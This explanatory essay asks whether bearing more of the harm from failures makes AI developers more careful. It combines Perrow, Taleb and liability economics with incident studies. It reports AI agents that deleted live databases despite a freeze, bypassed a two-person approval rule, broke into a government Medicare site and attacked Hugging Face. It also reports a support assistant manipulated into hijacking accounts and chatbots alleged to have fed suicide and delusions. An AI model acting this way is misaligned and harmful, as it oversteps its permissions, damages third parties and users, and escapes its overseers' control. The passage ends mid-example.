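# Does Being Close to Failures Make AI Developers More Careful?

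## What does it mean for a developer to be close to a failure?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide how thoroughly to test a system and when to release it, but they bear only part of the harm when it fails. The rest falls on the businesses that deploy the system, the people who use it, and sometimes people who have no connection to it. Lawyers, economists and students of industrial accidents have long suspected that people make fewer mistakes when they will suffer from them. If that holds for AI, a company that is close to its failures, in the sense that it bears more of the harm they cause, should take more care than one that bears less.

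The idea goes back at least to the laws about builders in the code of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, quoted in Mount Royal University's *Building Codes Where Strict In 1772 BCE* (2014). If a badly built house collapsed and killed its owner, the builder was put to death. If it killed the owner's son, the builder's son was put to death. If it killed a slave, the builder owed the owner a slave of equal value. If it ruined property, he had to replace what was lost and rebuild the house at his own expense. Each penalty matches the builder's loss to the owner's, even when that means killing a child who had no part in the work. These laws cover the owner, his household and his goods, but not a passer-by hit by a falling wall.

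Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, discuss Hammurabi's law that a builder be put to death if a house he built collapses and kills its owner. They call it "the best risk-management rule ever". They argue that a builder always knows more about a house than the client does, and can save money where nobody will look, above all in the foundations. Inspection doesn't help much, they say, because it is easier to hide a risk than to find one. The law instead makes the builder fear a collapse by giving him skin in the game, which means having something of his own to lose.

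They also put the temptation into mathematics. Picture a manager who takes a share γ of the gains in every good period and pays nothing back when a loss comes, except that the loss ends the job. Let F be the chance that a period goes well and G the average gain when it does. The manager can then expect to collect about

γ × G × F / (1 − F)

The fraction is the average number of good periods before the first bad one, which is 9 if F is 0.9 and 99 if F is 0.99. The formula doesn't include the size of the loss. If the manager swaps a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million for a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $100 million, the expected loss per period rises tenfold, from $100,000 to $1 million, and the manager's expected pay rises elevenfold. A manager who had to share in the losses would have a reason to refuse the swap.

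For Taleb and Sandis, exposure to failure works as a filter as well as through fear. Bad drivers are in the crashes they cause, so sooner or later they are off the road and stop killing other people. Hammurabi's code filtered out bad judges in the same way. A judge who blundered in a case paid a heavy fine and lost the office for good, according to the introduction to the code in the Ancient History Sourcebook. A filter works even on people who never think ahead, but it is slow, and somebody has to get hurt first.

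Taleb and Sandis reason from incentives and do not base their argument on any record of how Babylonian houses fared. They present their rule as necessary for safety but perhaps not sufficient.

### The boiler and the people around it

The example of a gas boiler makes the terms easier to remember. A company designs and builds the boiler. A landlord buys it and installs it in a block of flats, where a tenant uses it for hot water. The boiler then explodes, wrecking the tenant's flat and bringing down a wall on a neighbour, who heats with electricity.

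In AI, the boiler maker corresponds to the *developer*, the company that trains a model, including the people who decide how to test it and when to release it. The landlord corresponds to the *deployer*, a business or public body that uses a developer's model in its own product or operations. The tenant is the *user*. The neighbour is a *third party*, someone harmed by a system who did not build, buy or use it. One company can have several of these roles at once, as a boiler maker does when it heats its offices with its own boilers.

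A decision-maker's *exposure* is the share of a failure's total harm that it bears, in money, injury or lost business. If the explosion does $1 million of damage and the maker loses $200,000 in compensation and lost sales, its exposure is 20 per cent. If nobody pays the neighbour for the wall, the damage to the wall is an *externality*, a cost that an activity imposes on others and that the person who chose the activity does not pay. If a court orders the maker to pay for the wall, the maker *internalises* that cost.

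*Care* is anything the maker spends or gives up to make a failure less likely or less harmful. Fitting a better valve counts, and so does delaying a new model for a few more months of tests. Greater exposure should lead to more care, because a maker that pays for all of the damage has a stronger reason to fit the valve than one that pays for a fifth of it. Economists have a formal model of how much care a given exposure will produce.

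### Four kinds of exposure

An engineer who stands beside a boiler during a pressure test is in bodily danger. If the boiler bursts when nobody is in the room, the company still suffers damage to its own systems because it loses the test hall. If a boiler bursts in a customer's building, it costs the company money through damages, fines and lost sales. The remaining kind of closeness is a share in a catastrophe that hits everyone, which a boiler illustrates poorly unless the explosion destroys the whole town, including the factory and the owner's house.

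A developer can be close to some kinds of failure and far from others. A language model's wrong answer about somebody's medicine will not injure the people who trained it. But their company may be badly exposed through its own systems if it lets the model work on its code and servers. How much money the company stands to lose depends on its contracts, the courts and how easily customers can leave. In a catastrophe its staff could lose everything, although their loss would be a tiny share of the total. Whether that prospect restrains them is a separate question.

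Exposure can also be uneven within a company. The engineer faces the physical danger and the shareholders risk their money, while the manager who sets the release date may face little of either risk. Taleb and Sandis give a rough measure of this from finance, where managers who lose money do not hand back earlier bonuses. Between 2000 and 2010, they write, investors in the American stock market lost up to $2 trillion compared with holding cash or treasury bills, while corporate managers received more than $400 billion in pay.

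People can also be exposed to a failure without risking the same kind of harm it does to others. Taleb and Sandis want cooks to taste their own food and helicopter mechanics to take random flights in the helicopters they repair, but they don't ask healthy makers of a cancer drug to take it. The person responsible can instead stand to lose money or reputation, as when a surgeon's visible mistake drives away future patients. Reputation protects people less well when the harm is hard to see or the person who caused it can blame someone else.

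### Perrow's four classes of victim

Exposure describes the person who makes the decision. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published in 1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow instead asked who gets hurt. His title refers to accidents that no amount of effort can completely prevent, because small failures in a complicated system combine in ways nobody foresaw. People could prevent most other accidents, so it matters who has a reason to.

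Perrow sorted victims by their distance from the controls, and Ohio University's *Book Review* sets out the classes in detail:

- operators, a group that Perrow drew widely enough to take in other workers on the site;
- other people inside the system who do not control it, such as a ship's passengers or a driver delivering to a chemical plant;
- bystanders, such as people on the ground where an airliner crashes;
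- fetuses and future generations, whom radiation and toxic chemicals can harm.

Perrow argued that as one moves outwards from the operators, the number of people at risk climbs steeply, their compensation for the risk shrinks, and they know less about what they face. The *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes the passage at length in its 1985 review of *Normal Accidents*. Operators are paid for the danger, while future generations get no benefit from the plant. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow judged that the risks to operators may be bearable, those to users and bystanders less so, and those to future generations least of all.

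In the boiler example, the tenant counts as a passenger and the neighbour as a bystander. The boiler maker is harder to place, because Perrow's operators run the plant but don't design it or set its production targets. The people who do may work in an office in another city and belong to none of the four classes. Operators often believe they can't follow every safety rule and still produce enough to keep their jobs, and they usually get the blame when something goes wrong. So the person in the most physical danger may have very little say in how careful the company is.

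A company can also move danger further from itself. Perrow found that in petrochemicals, less experienced contract workers did the riskiest jobs, and the industry's safety figures left out their deaths. Some technologies are also by nature fairly safe for the staff who run them. A chemical plant needs only a few operators in a control room, so a large toxic release mainly threatens people outside the plant.

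Who the victims are may matter as well as how many there are. Perrow compared aircraft with ships, which have far more accidents. Pilots and ships' captains both travel in the craft they command, so danger to the person at the controls cannot by itself explain the gap. Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents* lists the social differences he noted, including government regulation, pressure to keep to schedules, how freely the crew talk to the captain, and the social status of the people who travel. The argument behind the last is that flying became safer partly because influential people fly. This is plausible, because a deckhand on a tanker may want a safe ship as much as a politician who flies every week wants safe aircraft, but the politician has more power to bring about improvements.

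Financial incentives work in the same direction. Perrow thought airlines were unusually well placed to support safety because their "profits are tied to safety". Airlines can lose passengers who are afraid to fly, a risk that oil tankers don't face. Insurance may also make shipowners complacent, since making a ship safer can cost more than replacing it.

Influence also affects whether a company has to pay for a failure at all. Leo Tasca, a graduate student of Perrow's, studied four ship collisions that had both official investigations and court records. In all four, the official finding on the probable cause neglected or ignored the facts that would have made the shipowner liable, but the court made the owner pay. Perrow suspected that investigators favoured shipowners because shipping had weak unions and scattered customers, and that this happened less in aviation because its organised interests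 were stronger.

Four collisions are too few to support much confidence in the comparison, and the two industries differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of who is on board. Hetherington and colleagues (2006), in a review of safety at sea, list other causes Perrow gave for error in shipping, including economic pressure and the difficulty of international regulation. According to the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*'s review, Perrow's first edition held that airlines had failed to improve their safety record despite the profit motive, so that motive was evidently not enough either. By the time of his encyclopedia article, he accepted that civil aviation's accident rate had fallen.

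### Three questions to ask of any developer

Being close to a failure can make a developer careful in a way that helps other people only if the harm reaches the developer, the developer expects it to, and the precautions the developer takes also protect others.

The harm from a failure often does not reach the developer, and sometimes a company arranges things that way. Perrow gives the example of the drug firm Hoffmann-La Roche, which knew that a process at its plant in Seveso, in northern Italy, produced the poison dioxin. By his account, the firm would not allow that production in Switzerland, where it had its headquarters, and told plant officials to pay neighbours readily for farm animals that kept dying. Even when harm does reach a company, the company may not care if it can make more money another way. Perrow describes a large reinsurer, a company that insures other insurers, which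 found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than it could save by preventing losses. It cut back its property inspectors and took on riskier buildings. More of the buildings it covered burned or blew up, but the currency gains more than covered the claims. Perrow calls this the "socialization of risk", because the public had to live with the extra fires.

Closeness also depends on whether the developer expects the failure to hurt it. A boiler maker that is sure its boilers never explode will not fit a safety valve, however large the damages would be. In the early years of the American space shuttle, managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure on a flight at about 1 in 100,000 or lower, while the engineers and technicians who worked closer to the equipment put it at about 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. A manager who believes the first figure will give a disaster a thousandth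 of the weight that an engineer gives it at 1 in 100, even if both would suffer equally.

A good record is weak reassurance when losses are rare and enormous, because most results are then better than the true average. Taleb and Sandis calculate that in one standard distribution of this type, more than 90 per cent of results are better than the average. They concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies can take more risk because of that investment. These executives would bear a real loss but do not believe it will happen.

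*Does the care also protect others?* A *shared safeguard* is a precaution that protects both the developer and outsiders. A valve that stops a boiler from bursting is one, because it protects the tenant's kitchen as well as the maker's test hall. A thick wall around the test hall protects people at the maker's site but not the tenant. Some precautions protect the maker but harm outsiders. When an unattended reactor at Seveso exploded, a safety device saved the plant by releasing the poison through a stack, and it drifted over the neighbouring community. DuPont's nineteenth-century powder works on the Brandywine river in Delaware also directed the danger away from the plant, with a better result. The company built the walls facing the river out of flimsy material so that the frequent explosions would blow out over the water and spare the sheds next door.

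## Who is hurt first, and who is hurt most, when AI systems fail?

Published records of AI failures mostly describe harm to people outside the company that developed the system. It is hard to tell whether outsiders suffer most of the harm or whether failures that hurt them are more likely to become public. Individual cases are easier to start with because they show who lost what and sometimes who paid.

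### Businesses that deploy AI

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI *agent*, a system that can take actions such as running commands as well as produce text. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the app's live database. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

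Replit, the company that sells the agent, recovered the data, according to a news report quoted in blogs.ua.es' *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs says Replit also refunded Lemkin and promised to separate the agent from live systems. Tom's Hardware reported that Lemkin would not trust Replit with another project. So the failure disrupted the customer's work and left Replit with a refund, repairs and lost business.

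PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, suffered a worse failure on 24 April 2026. It was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was supposed to be working on a test version of the software. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*, the agent used an access token with very broad permissions to delete the live database and its backups at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

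*AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and restoring the business took 30 hours. Railway's chief executive stepped in to help recover data, but a full reconstruction was likely to take weeks. The rental firms suffered as well. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". It is unclear whether anyone compensated the firms.

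Lemkin and Crane could both cause problems for the companies that had failed them. Crane's account of the deletion drew 4.5 million views. Harm to a deployer can therefore quickly hurt the company that sold the agent, at least when the deployer has an audience.

### People who use chatbots

The most serious allegations against chatbot makers concern people who confided in the chatbots. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April at 16. They allege that, over months of conversations, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT gave him information about methods, offered to help him write a note and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death.

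Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks of Ontario, Canada, alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness, and that the episode cost him money and damaged his reputation.

A month later the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself that August. The estate alleges that ChatGPT strengthened his delusion that she was spying on him. If that is right, the chatbot first harmed a user and then contributed to the death of someone who had no part in the conversation.

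The cause of a delusion is harder to establish than the cause of a database deletion, which leaves a log. A delusion develops over weeks in private, so the families and OpenAI can dispute how much the chatbot contributed to it. The families bear these losses unless a court or a settlement makes OpenAI pay for part of them. Even then OpenAI would lose only money, so it can never bear the full loss from a death.

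### Third parties

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of program files and settings and created a small test file, but that there was no evidence it had accessed patients' records.

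OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company found it while reviewing old training and test runs after its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, about 12 weeks after the breach and four weeks after recording it. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. News of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

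Services Australia had no part in OpenAI's test, but its staff had to confirm the weakness and repair it. The government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review by its agencies. It is unclear whether OpenAI paid for any of this work. The breach may still hurt the company, because it strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Some third parties are customers of the company that harms them. In April 2026 hackers began to exploit an AI support assistant that Meta had introduced on Facebook and Instagram. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hackers got the assistant to link existing Instagram accounts to new email addresses and reset the passwords. They took over the accounts of ordinary people, the retailer Sephora and the former Obama White House, defaced some with pro-Iranian messages and offered others for sale. An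 owner could lose an account without having used the assistant.

### How researchers count the victims

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) labelled every group harmed in each of the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. The database is a public archive built mainly from news reports. Members of the public were harmed in 39 per cent of incidents, users in 35 per cent and vulnerable people in 34 per cent. "The public" here means people harmed in ordinary life who could not opt out, for example while walking down a street or crossing a border. The groups overlap, so a child harmed at school counts as both vulnerable and a member of the public.

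The label "user" also covers people in very different situations, such as drivers in Tesla crashes and people who saw false war news on TikTok.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents with systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They found that most incidents harmed people who had not chosen to interact with the system. They recorded up to two victims for each incident and assumed the worst outcome where a report left it unclear.

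An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues found the opposite. It used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, and in the vast majority the victim was the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which lets people attack strangers with *deepfakes*, realistic fake images, video or voices. Malicious use played a part in 198 of their 499 incidents.

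Many of the incidents with outside victims count as misuse rather than system failure, since a tool that makes a convincing deepfake is doing what its user wants. Most of the harm to users came from faults in development and testing, above all from models that stated falsehoods as fact. Li and colleagues conclude that testing a model's capabilities mostly protects the people who interact with it. If so, a developer that tests more thoroughly to keep its customers happy may do little to protect everyone else.

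Allmendinger and colleagues built the largest collection, with 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. They used language models to label the victim as an individual, a group, an organisation, society or nature, and to identify separately the companies that provided and deployed the system. This separation is useful, but the victim labels do not show how far the victim was from the developer. PocketOS chose to use an agent and Services Australia did not, but both would count as organisations.

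Other trackers are less helpful. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that its tracker sorts incidents by severity, cause and type of risk, but not by victim. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) labels victims automatically. Its label for *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* is "Business", which could mean the company under attack or the companies whose models attacked it.

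### What the databases leave out

These studies cannshow how often the developer is the victim. Richards and colleagues had no label for developers, and Li and colleagues put developers and deployers in one group. Better labels would not solve the problem, because harm inside a company seldom becomes public. Li and colleagues point out that companies have no duty or incentive to publish the problems they find while designing and testing their products. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings of companies listed in the United States and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them.

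The Medicare breach began in one of OpenAI's internal runs, and Australians learned of it because the agent had reached someone else's server. If the agent had broken into one of OpenAI's own servers, outsiders might never have heard about it. So the databases probably understate how often developers are hurt first, though nobody can say by how much.

Both archives that Li and colleagues used also miss harm that builds up slowly, because they define an incident as a single event. That definition works for a crash or a deleted database, but not for a gradual fall in the value of artists' work or in people's ability to think for themselves, since no single day's news contains the harm.

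The AI Incident Database depends partly on news coverage, and journalists favour surprising and controversial stories. Nearly all its reports are in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds of them each. The database's editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), state in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that it records public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim.

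*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers 487 public records about AI agents, of which 184, or 38 per cent, involved real harm to somebody. That share varied greatly with the source of the report. It was 95 per cent among failures that happened without an attacker, and under 2 per cent among weaknesses that researchers or vendors had responsibly disclosed. A registry with more reports from security researchers would therefore make agents look safer, even if their behaviour hadn't changed.

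Incident counts are also a poor measure of how much harm was done. Kumar and colleagues' registry counts each event once, however many people it affects. Weighting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on the ratings. When MIT asked two expert reviewers to rate ten incidents, their agreement scored 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

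### The first victim and the largest loser

The person harmed first is not always the one harmed most. Richards and colleagues describe a scam in which criminals reportedly used AI-generated images to impersonate the actor Brad Pitt. Over 18 months, they convinced a French interior decorator that she was in a relationship with him, and she sent them $850,000. The criminals harmed Pitt first, by misusing his likeness, but they harmed the decorator more.

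PocketOS lost its database before any rental firm noticed a problem. Who was hurt most depends on whether the rental firms' losses are counted separately or together. Suppose, with invented figures, that the outage cost PocketOS $100,000 and each of 100 rental firms $3,000. PocketOS would be the largest single loser, but the rental firms together would have lost three times as much. A developer that compensated PocketOS in full but not the rental firms would pay for a quarter of the damage.

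A company can also be the first one hurt by its own agent and still pass much of the harm on to others. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a 2025 case in which Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. The agent inherited an engineer's high-level access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. It took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon was close to this failure, since it had built the agent and was using it on its own systems. But the outage also cut off people who had never dealt with the agent. Thirteen hours without a service may matter far more to a small business that depends on it than to Amazon.

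So a developer that suffers first may still bear only a small share of the harm.

### How harm moves away from the developer

Selling through other companies puts distance between a developer and the people its model harms. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the agent and Railway the cloud storage, while PocketOS decided where the agent would work. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access. Each company controlled part of what went wrong, so each could blame the others. Developers have used this defence before. When a hospital system for predicting sepsis made far more errors than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson replied that customers had been able to adjust it.

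Distance from the customer cannot be the whole explanation, however. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in almost 45 per cent of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, but in only 33 per cent of those with a recorded response. A direct link to the victim therefore did not make a public response more likely.

The victim's standing may matter more. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, the company opened an official investigation within a month. Richards and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence that organisations get better responses than individuals, which fits Perrow's suspicion that safety improves faster when the people at risk have influence.

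When an agent acts on outside systems, the victim also may not know whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of requests an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else. That company can see the traffic but cannot identify the account behind it, so it cannot seek compensation. Services Australia learned about the June breach because OpenAI told it, although late, but attackers who use AI do not notify their victims. In Allmendinger and colleagues' collection, nearly 45 per cent of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use have no named provider or deployer.

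Delay weakens the connection even when the company's name is known. Allmendinger and colleagues found a typical gap of 117 days between the start of a harm and the date under which a database listed it, among incidents where they could establish both. For a quarter of these incidents, the gap was at least 485 days. By then the developer may have replaced the model, and the manager who approved its release may have collected a bonus and moved to another job.

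A developer may never face consequences for harm spread thinly over many people. If a model's mistakes cost ten million people $5 each, the total is $50 million, but no single victim has a reason to hire a lawyer. On a smaller scale, some magazine editors received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online submission pages, and they would struggle to trace those submissions to any one developer.

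The filings that Allmendinger and colleagues examined suggest that companies do not expect to pay for harms to society at large, such as disinformation. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about risks that could affect the value of their shares. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk, before an incident or soon after it, for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society. The researchers could not see what the incidents cost the companies, so some of the undisclosed harms may have been expensive. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving unsafe or unreliable systems, companies named only themselves as victims in the relevant passages.

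## How much care does a developer choose when it bears only part of the harm?

When a developer bears only part of the harm from its failures, the care it takes depends on how much care costs and how quickly care reduces the risk. A developer that bears half the harm will not necessarily take half as much care as one that bears all of it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out a simple version of the standard economic model of accidents, which can be used to work out how much care the developer will choose.

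A company chooses an amount x to spend on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, although each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm H. The cost to society as a whole is then

x + p(x) × H

which is the spending on care plus the *expected harm*, meaning the harm multiplied by its chance. The best level of care makes this sum as small as possible. A developer whose exposure is s, so that it bears only that share of the harm, will instead minimise its own costs:

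x + s × p(x) × H

Imagine the developer deciding whether to spend one more dollar. That dollar lowers the expected harm by −p′(x) × H, where p′(x) is the slope of p, which is negative because care reduces the risk. The developer gains only its own share of the reduction, so it stops spending when

s × (−p′(x)) × H = 1

A developer keeps spending on care until another dollar would save it exactly one dollar. A developer that bears a smaller share of the harm stops after spending less. If even the first dollar would save it less than a dollar, it spends nothing.

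### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a failure would do $1 billion of harm and that a developer taking no care has a 10 per cent chance of one. Let

p(x) = 0.1 × exp(−x/10)

where x is in millions of dollars. Under this formula every $6.9 million of care halves the remaining risk. The stopping condition becomes 10 × s × exp(−x/10) = 1, which gives

x = 10 × ln(10 × s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. When s is 0.1 or less, the developer spends nothing.

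| Share of harm the developer bears | Spending on care | Chance of failure | Developer's expected loss | Other people's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $23.0m | 1% | $10m | $0 |
| 50% | $16.1m | 2% | $10m | $10m |
| 20% | $6.9m | 5% | $10m | $40m |
| 10% | $0 | 10% | $10m | $90m |

Halving the developer's exposure from 100 to 50 per cent cuts its spending by only 30 per cent but doubles the risk. The developer's own expected loss is $10 million in every row, so other people bear the whole increase in expected harm.

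At an exposure of 20 per cent, the developer stops spending on care when one more dollar would prevent $5 of expected harm, because only $1 of that saving would be its own. At 10 per cent, it spends nothing, because even the first dollar would prevent $10 of expected harm and save the developer only $1.

A small rise in the developer's share of the harm may therefore not make it more careful. If a court ruling raised this developer's share from 2 to 8 per cent, victims would get more compensation, but the developer would still spend nothing on care. Above 10 per cent, each doubling of its share halves the risk. The 10 per cent threshold depends on the formula used here, and a developer with a very cheap and effective precaution available would pay for it at a much lower share.

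A developer can also bear a different share of the harm from each kind of failure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a study of insurance for the companies building the most advanced AI, Trout (2025) argues that markets discipline companies more for accidents that hurt their customers than for accidents that hurt outsiders. A customer whose database disappears can switch to another company, but a stranger whose account a hacker has stolen may not be a customer at all. The same developer might bear 50 per cent of the first loss and 5 per cent of the second. According to the table, it would then work hard to prevent the first and ignore the second.

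### Overconfidence and competition

The model assumes that the developer knows how likely a failure is, but a developer may be as optimistic as the space shuttle's managers were. Trout considers overconfidence a particular danger in a young industry with many start-ups. If a developer bears the full $1 billion of harm but believes failure is a tenth as likely as it is, it expects the first dollar of care to save it $1 instead of $10, so it spends nothing and runs a 10 per cent risk. A realistic developer that bore only a tenth of the harm would do the same.

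A developer's care depends on the share of the harm it bears multiplied by how likely it thinks failure is. A developer that bears half of the harm and thinks failure is half as likely as it really is will behave like one that bears a quarter and judges the risk correctly. Making an overconfident company liable for more of the harm may help less than showing it good evidence of the danger.

Competition makes care more expensive for a developer, because a rival may win some of its customers if testing delays a new model. Suppose that each $1 million spent on care also shifts $1 million of the developer's profit to the rival. The developer would then spend $16.1 million on care and leave a 2 per cent risk, even though it bears all of the harm. The lost profit is a cost to the developer but not to society, because the rival gains it.

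Trout also discusses the hope of a government bailout, which directly lowers a developer's exposure. A developer that expects the government to cover half of its losses has an exposure of 50 per cent, no matter who is legally liable.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Even a company that is legally responsible for all the harm it causes can lose no more than it owns. Shavell analysed this as the *judgment-proof* problem, in which someone cannot pay in full for the harm they are liable for. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm will lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives them no reason to be careful. His corporate example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear power station capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

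If the company's assets are A, it minimises

x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and A)

Suppose, under the same risk formula as before, that a failure would do $100 billion of harm and the developer has $1 billion. The developer still spends $23.0 million and leaves a 1 per cent risk, because it still stands to lose only $1 billion. If it had to bear the full cost, it would spend $69.1 million and reduce the risk to 0.01 per cent. The extra $46.1 million would cut the expected harm from $1 billion to $10 million.

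Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company takes no more care if the harm gets larger. This developer would spend the same $23.0 million if a failure did $1 trillion of harm. A developer with $10 billion would spend $46.1 million and leave a 0.1 per cent risk, which is still ten times the risk it would leave if it had to pay for all the harm. Shavell derived the effect from theory and did not test it on real companies.

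A developer that bears only part of the harm may also start a project that costs society more than it earns. Suppose that a new model would earn the developer $50 million before safety costs and damages. Even with the level of care that is best for society, the project would cost $69.1 million in precautions and $10 million in expected harm. But the developer would spend only $23.0 million on care and expect to bear $10 million of the harm itself. It would therefore expect to make $17 million and go ahead, leaving other people with an expected loss of $990 million.

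How much care a company takes depends partly on the legal rule. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because taking enough care frees it from liability altogether, whereas under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely.

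In the $100 billion example, suppose a court holds a developer liable only if it spent less than $69.1 million on care. A developer with $1 billion would rather be negligent, because spending $23.0 million on care and risking everything it has would cost it only $33.0 million on average, including expected liability. A developer with about $37 billion would meet the standard, whereas under strict liability it would spend only about $59 million on care. This advantage of the negligence rule depends on courts knowing how much care is right, which would be difficult for a new technology.

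### Paying for care with money the company may lose

Shavell assumed that taking care does not reduce what a company has left to pay its victims. This assumption fits precautions that take attention or effort, such as driving carefully, but many precautions cost money. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that when care costs money, a company that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little.

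Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain how. If an accident bankrupts the company, its victims will take everything it has left. A dollar that it spent on care beforehand is a dollar it would have lost anyway. When the chance of an accident is p, a dollar of care therefore costs the company only 1 − p dollars on average, and the victims in effect pay the rest. On the other hand, the company has less left to protect. It minimises

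x + p(x) × (A − x)

This changes little for the developer with $1 billion. It spends $22.9 million instead of $23.0 million, because a 1 per cent chance of failure makes each dollar of care only about one cent cheaper. The discount would matter more to a company with a 50 per cent chance of ruin, because its care would cost half as much.

By Miceli and Segerson's formula, a company spends too much on care only if its remaining assets would cover more than a fraction 1 − p of the harm, where p is the risk that would remain with the best level of care. If that risk is 1 per cent, the assets must cover more than 99 per cent of the harm. Beard's complication therefore gives little reason to expect enough care from a developer whose assets would cover only 1 per cent of a $100 billion failure.

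### Precautions that limit the damage

These calculations all concern care that makes a failure less likely. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, point out that other precautions make a failure less harmful. For example, good navigation equipment helps a ship avoid a wreck, while lifeboats save lives after one.

A judgment-proof company has a reason to buy navigation equipment, since a wreck would cost it everything it has. But it may have no reason to buy lifeboats if it would lose all its assets with or without them, because saving lives would not reduce what it pays. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that such a company takes either the right amount of damage-limiting care or none at all, depending on whether that care can reduce the harm enough for the company to survive, at a cost worth paying.

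A developer with $1 billion might face a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would do $10 billion of harm. For $5 million, it could install a system that shuts down runaway agents and limits the harm to $2 billion. That would reduce the expected harm by $80 million, but the developer would gain nothing because it would lose its $1 billion either way. If the system limited the harm to $400 million, it would be worth buying because it would save the developer $6 million on average, more than its price.

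A shipping company without lifeboats may even spend too much on navigation, according to Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, because each wreck costs it more than it would with lifeboats. Similarly, a developer could put great effort into preventing failures but do very little to contain them. Its testing budget alone would then make it look unusually careful.

### Precautions that protect the developer alone

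The calculations also treat every precaution as a shared safeguard, like the boiler's valve. In *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?*, Cooter and Porat (2000) show why this matters with the example of John, a driver who is in a hurry and has a broken seat belt. Slowing from 30 to 25 miles an hour would lose him time he values at 100, but it would reduce the risk to himself by 75 and the risk to other people by 75. The total benefit of 150 is greater than the loss of 100, but John cares only about his own 75, so he keeps driving at 30.

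If John's own risk were 110 instead of 75, he would slow down for his own sake, and other people would be safer without anyone having to sue him.

Now suppose the seat belt works. In Cooter and Porat's example, wearing it is no burden and removes John's own risk from driving faster, so he has no selfish reason to slow down. Other people still face a risk of 75. On these figures, not slowing down gives the smallest total loss, because John would lose 100 by slowing down and spare other people only 75. But it is bad for anyone who was relying on John's fear of a crash.

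A developer may be able to protect itself without protecting outsiders, much as a seat belt protects a driver but not pedestrians. Suppose that a failure of its coding agent would destroy $500 million of the developer's own data and do $500 million of harm to outsiders, whom it does not have to compensate. It bears half of the harm, so by the earlier formula it spends $16.1 million on making the agent safer and leaves a 2 per cent risk of failure. It then finds that it can spend $2 million to keep backups where the agent can't reach them, which would cut its own loss from $500 million to $100 million.

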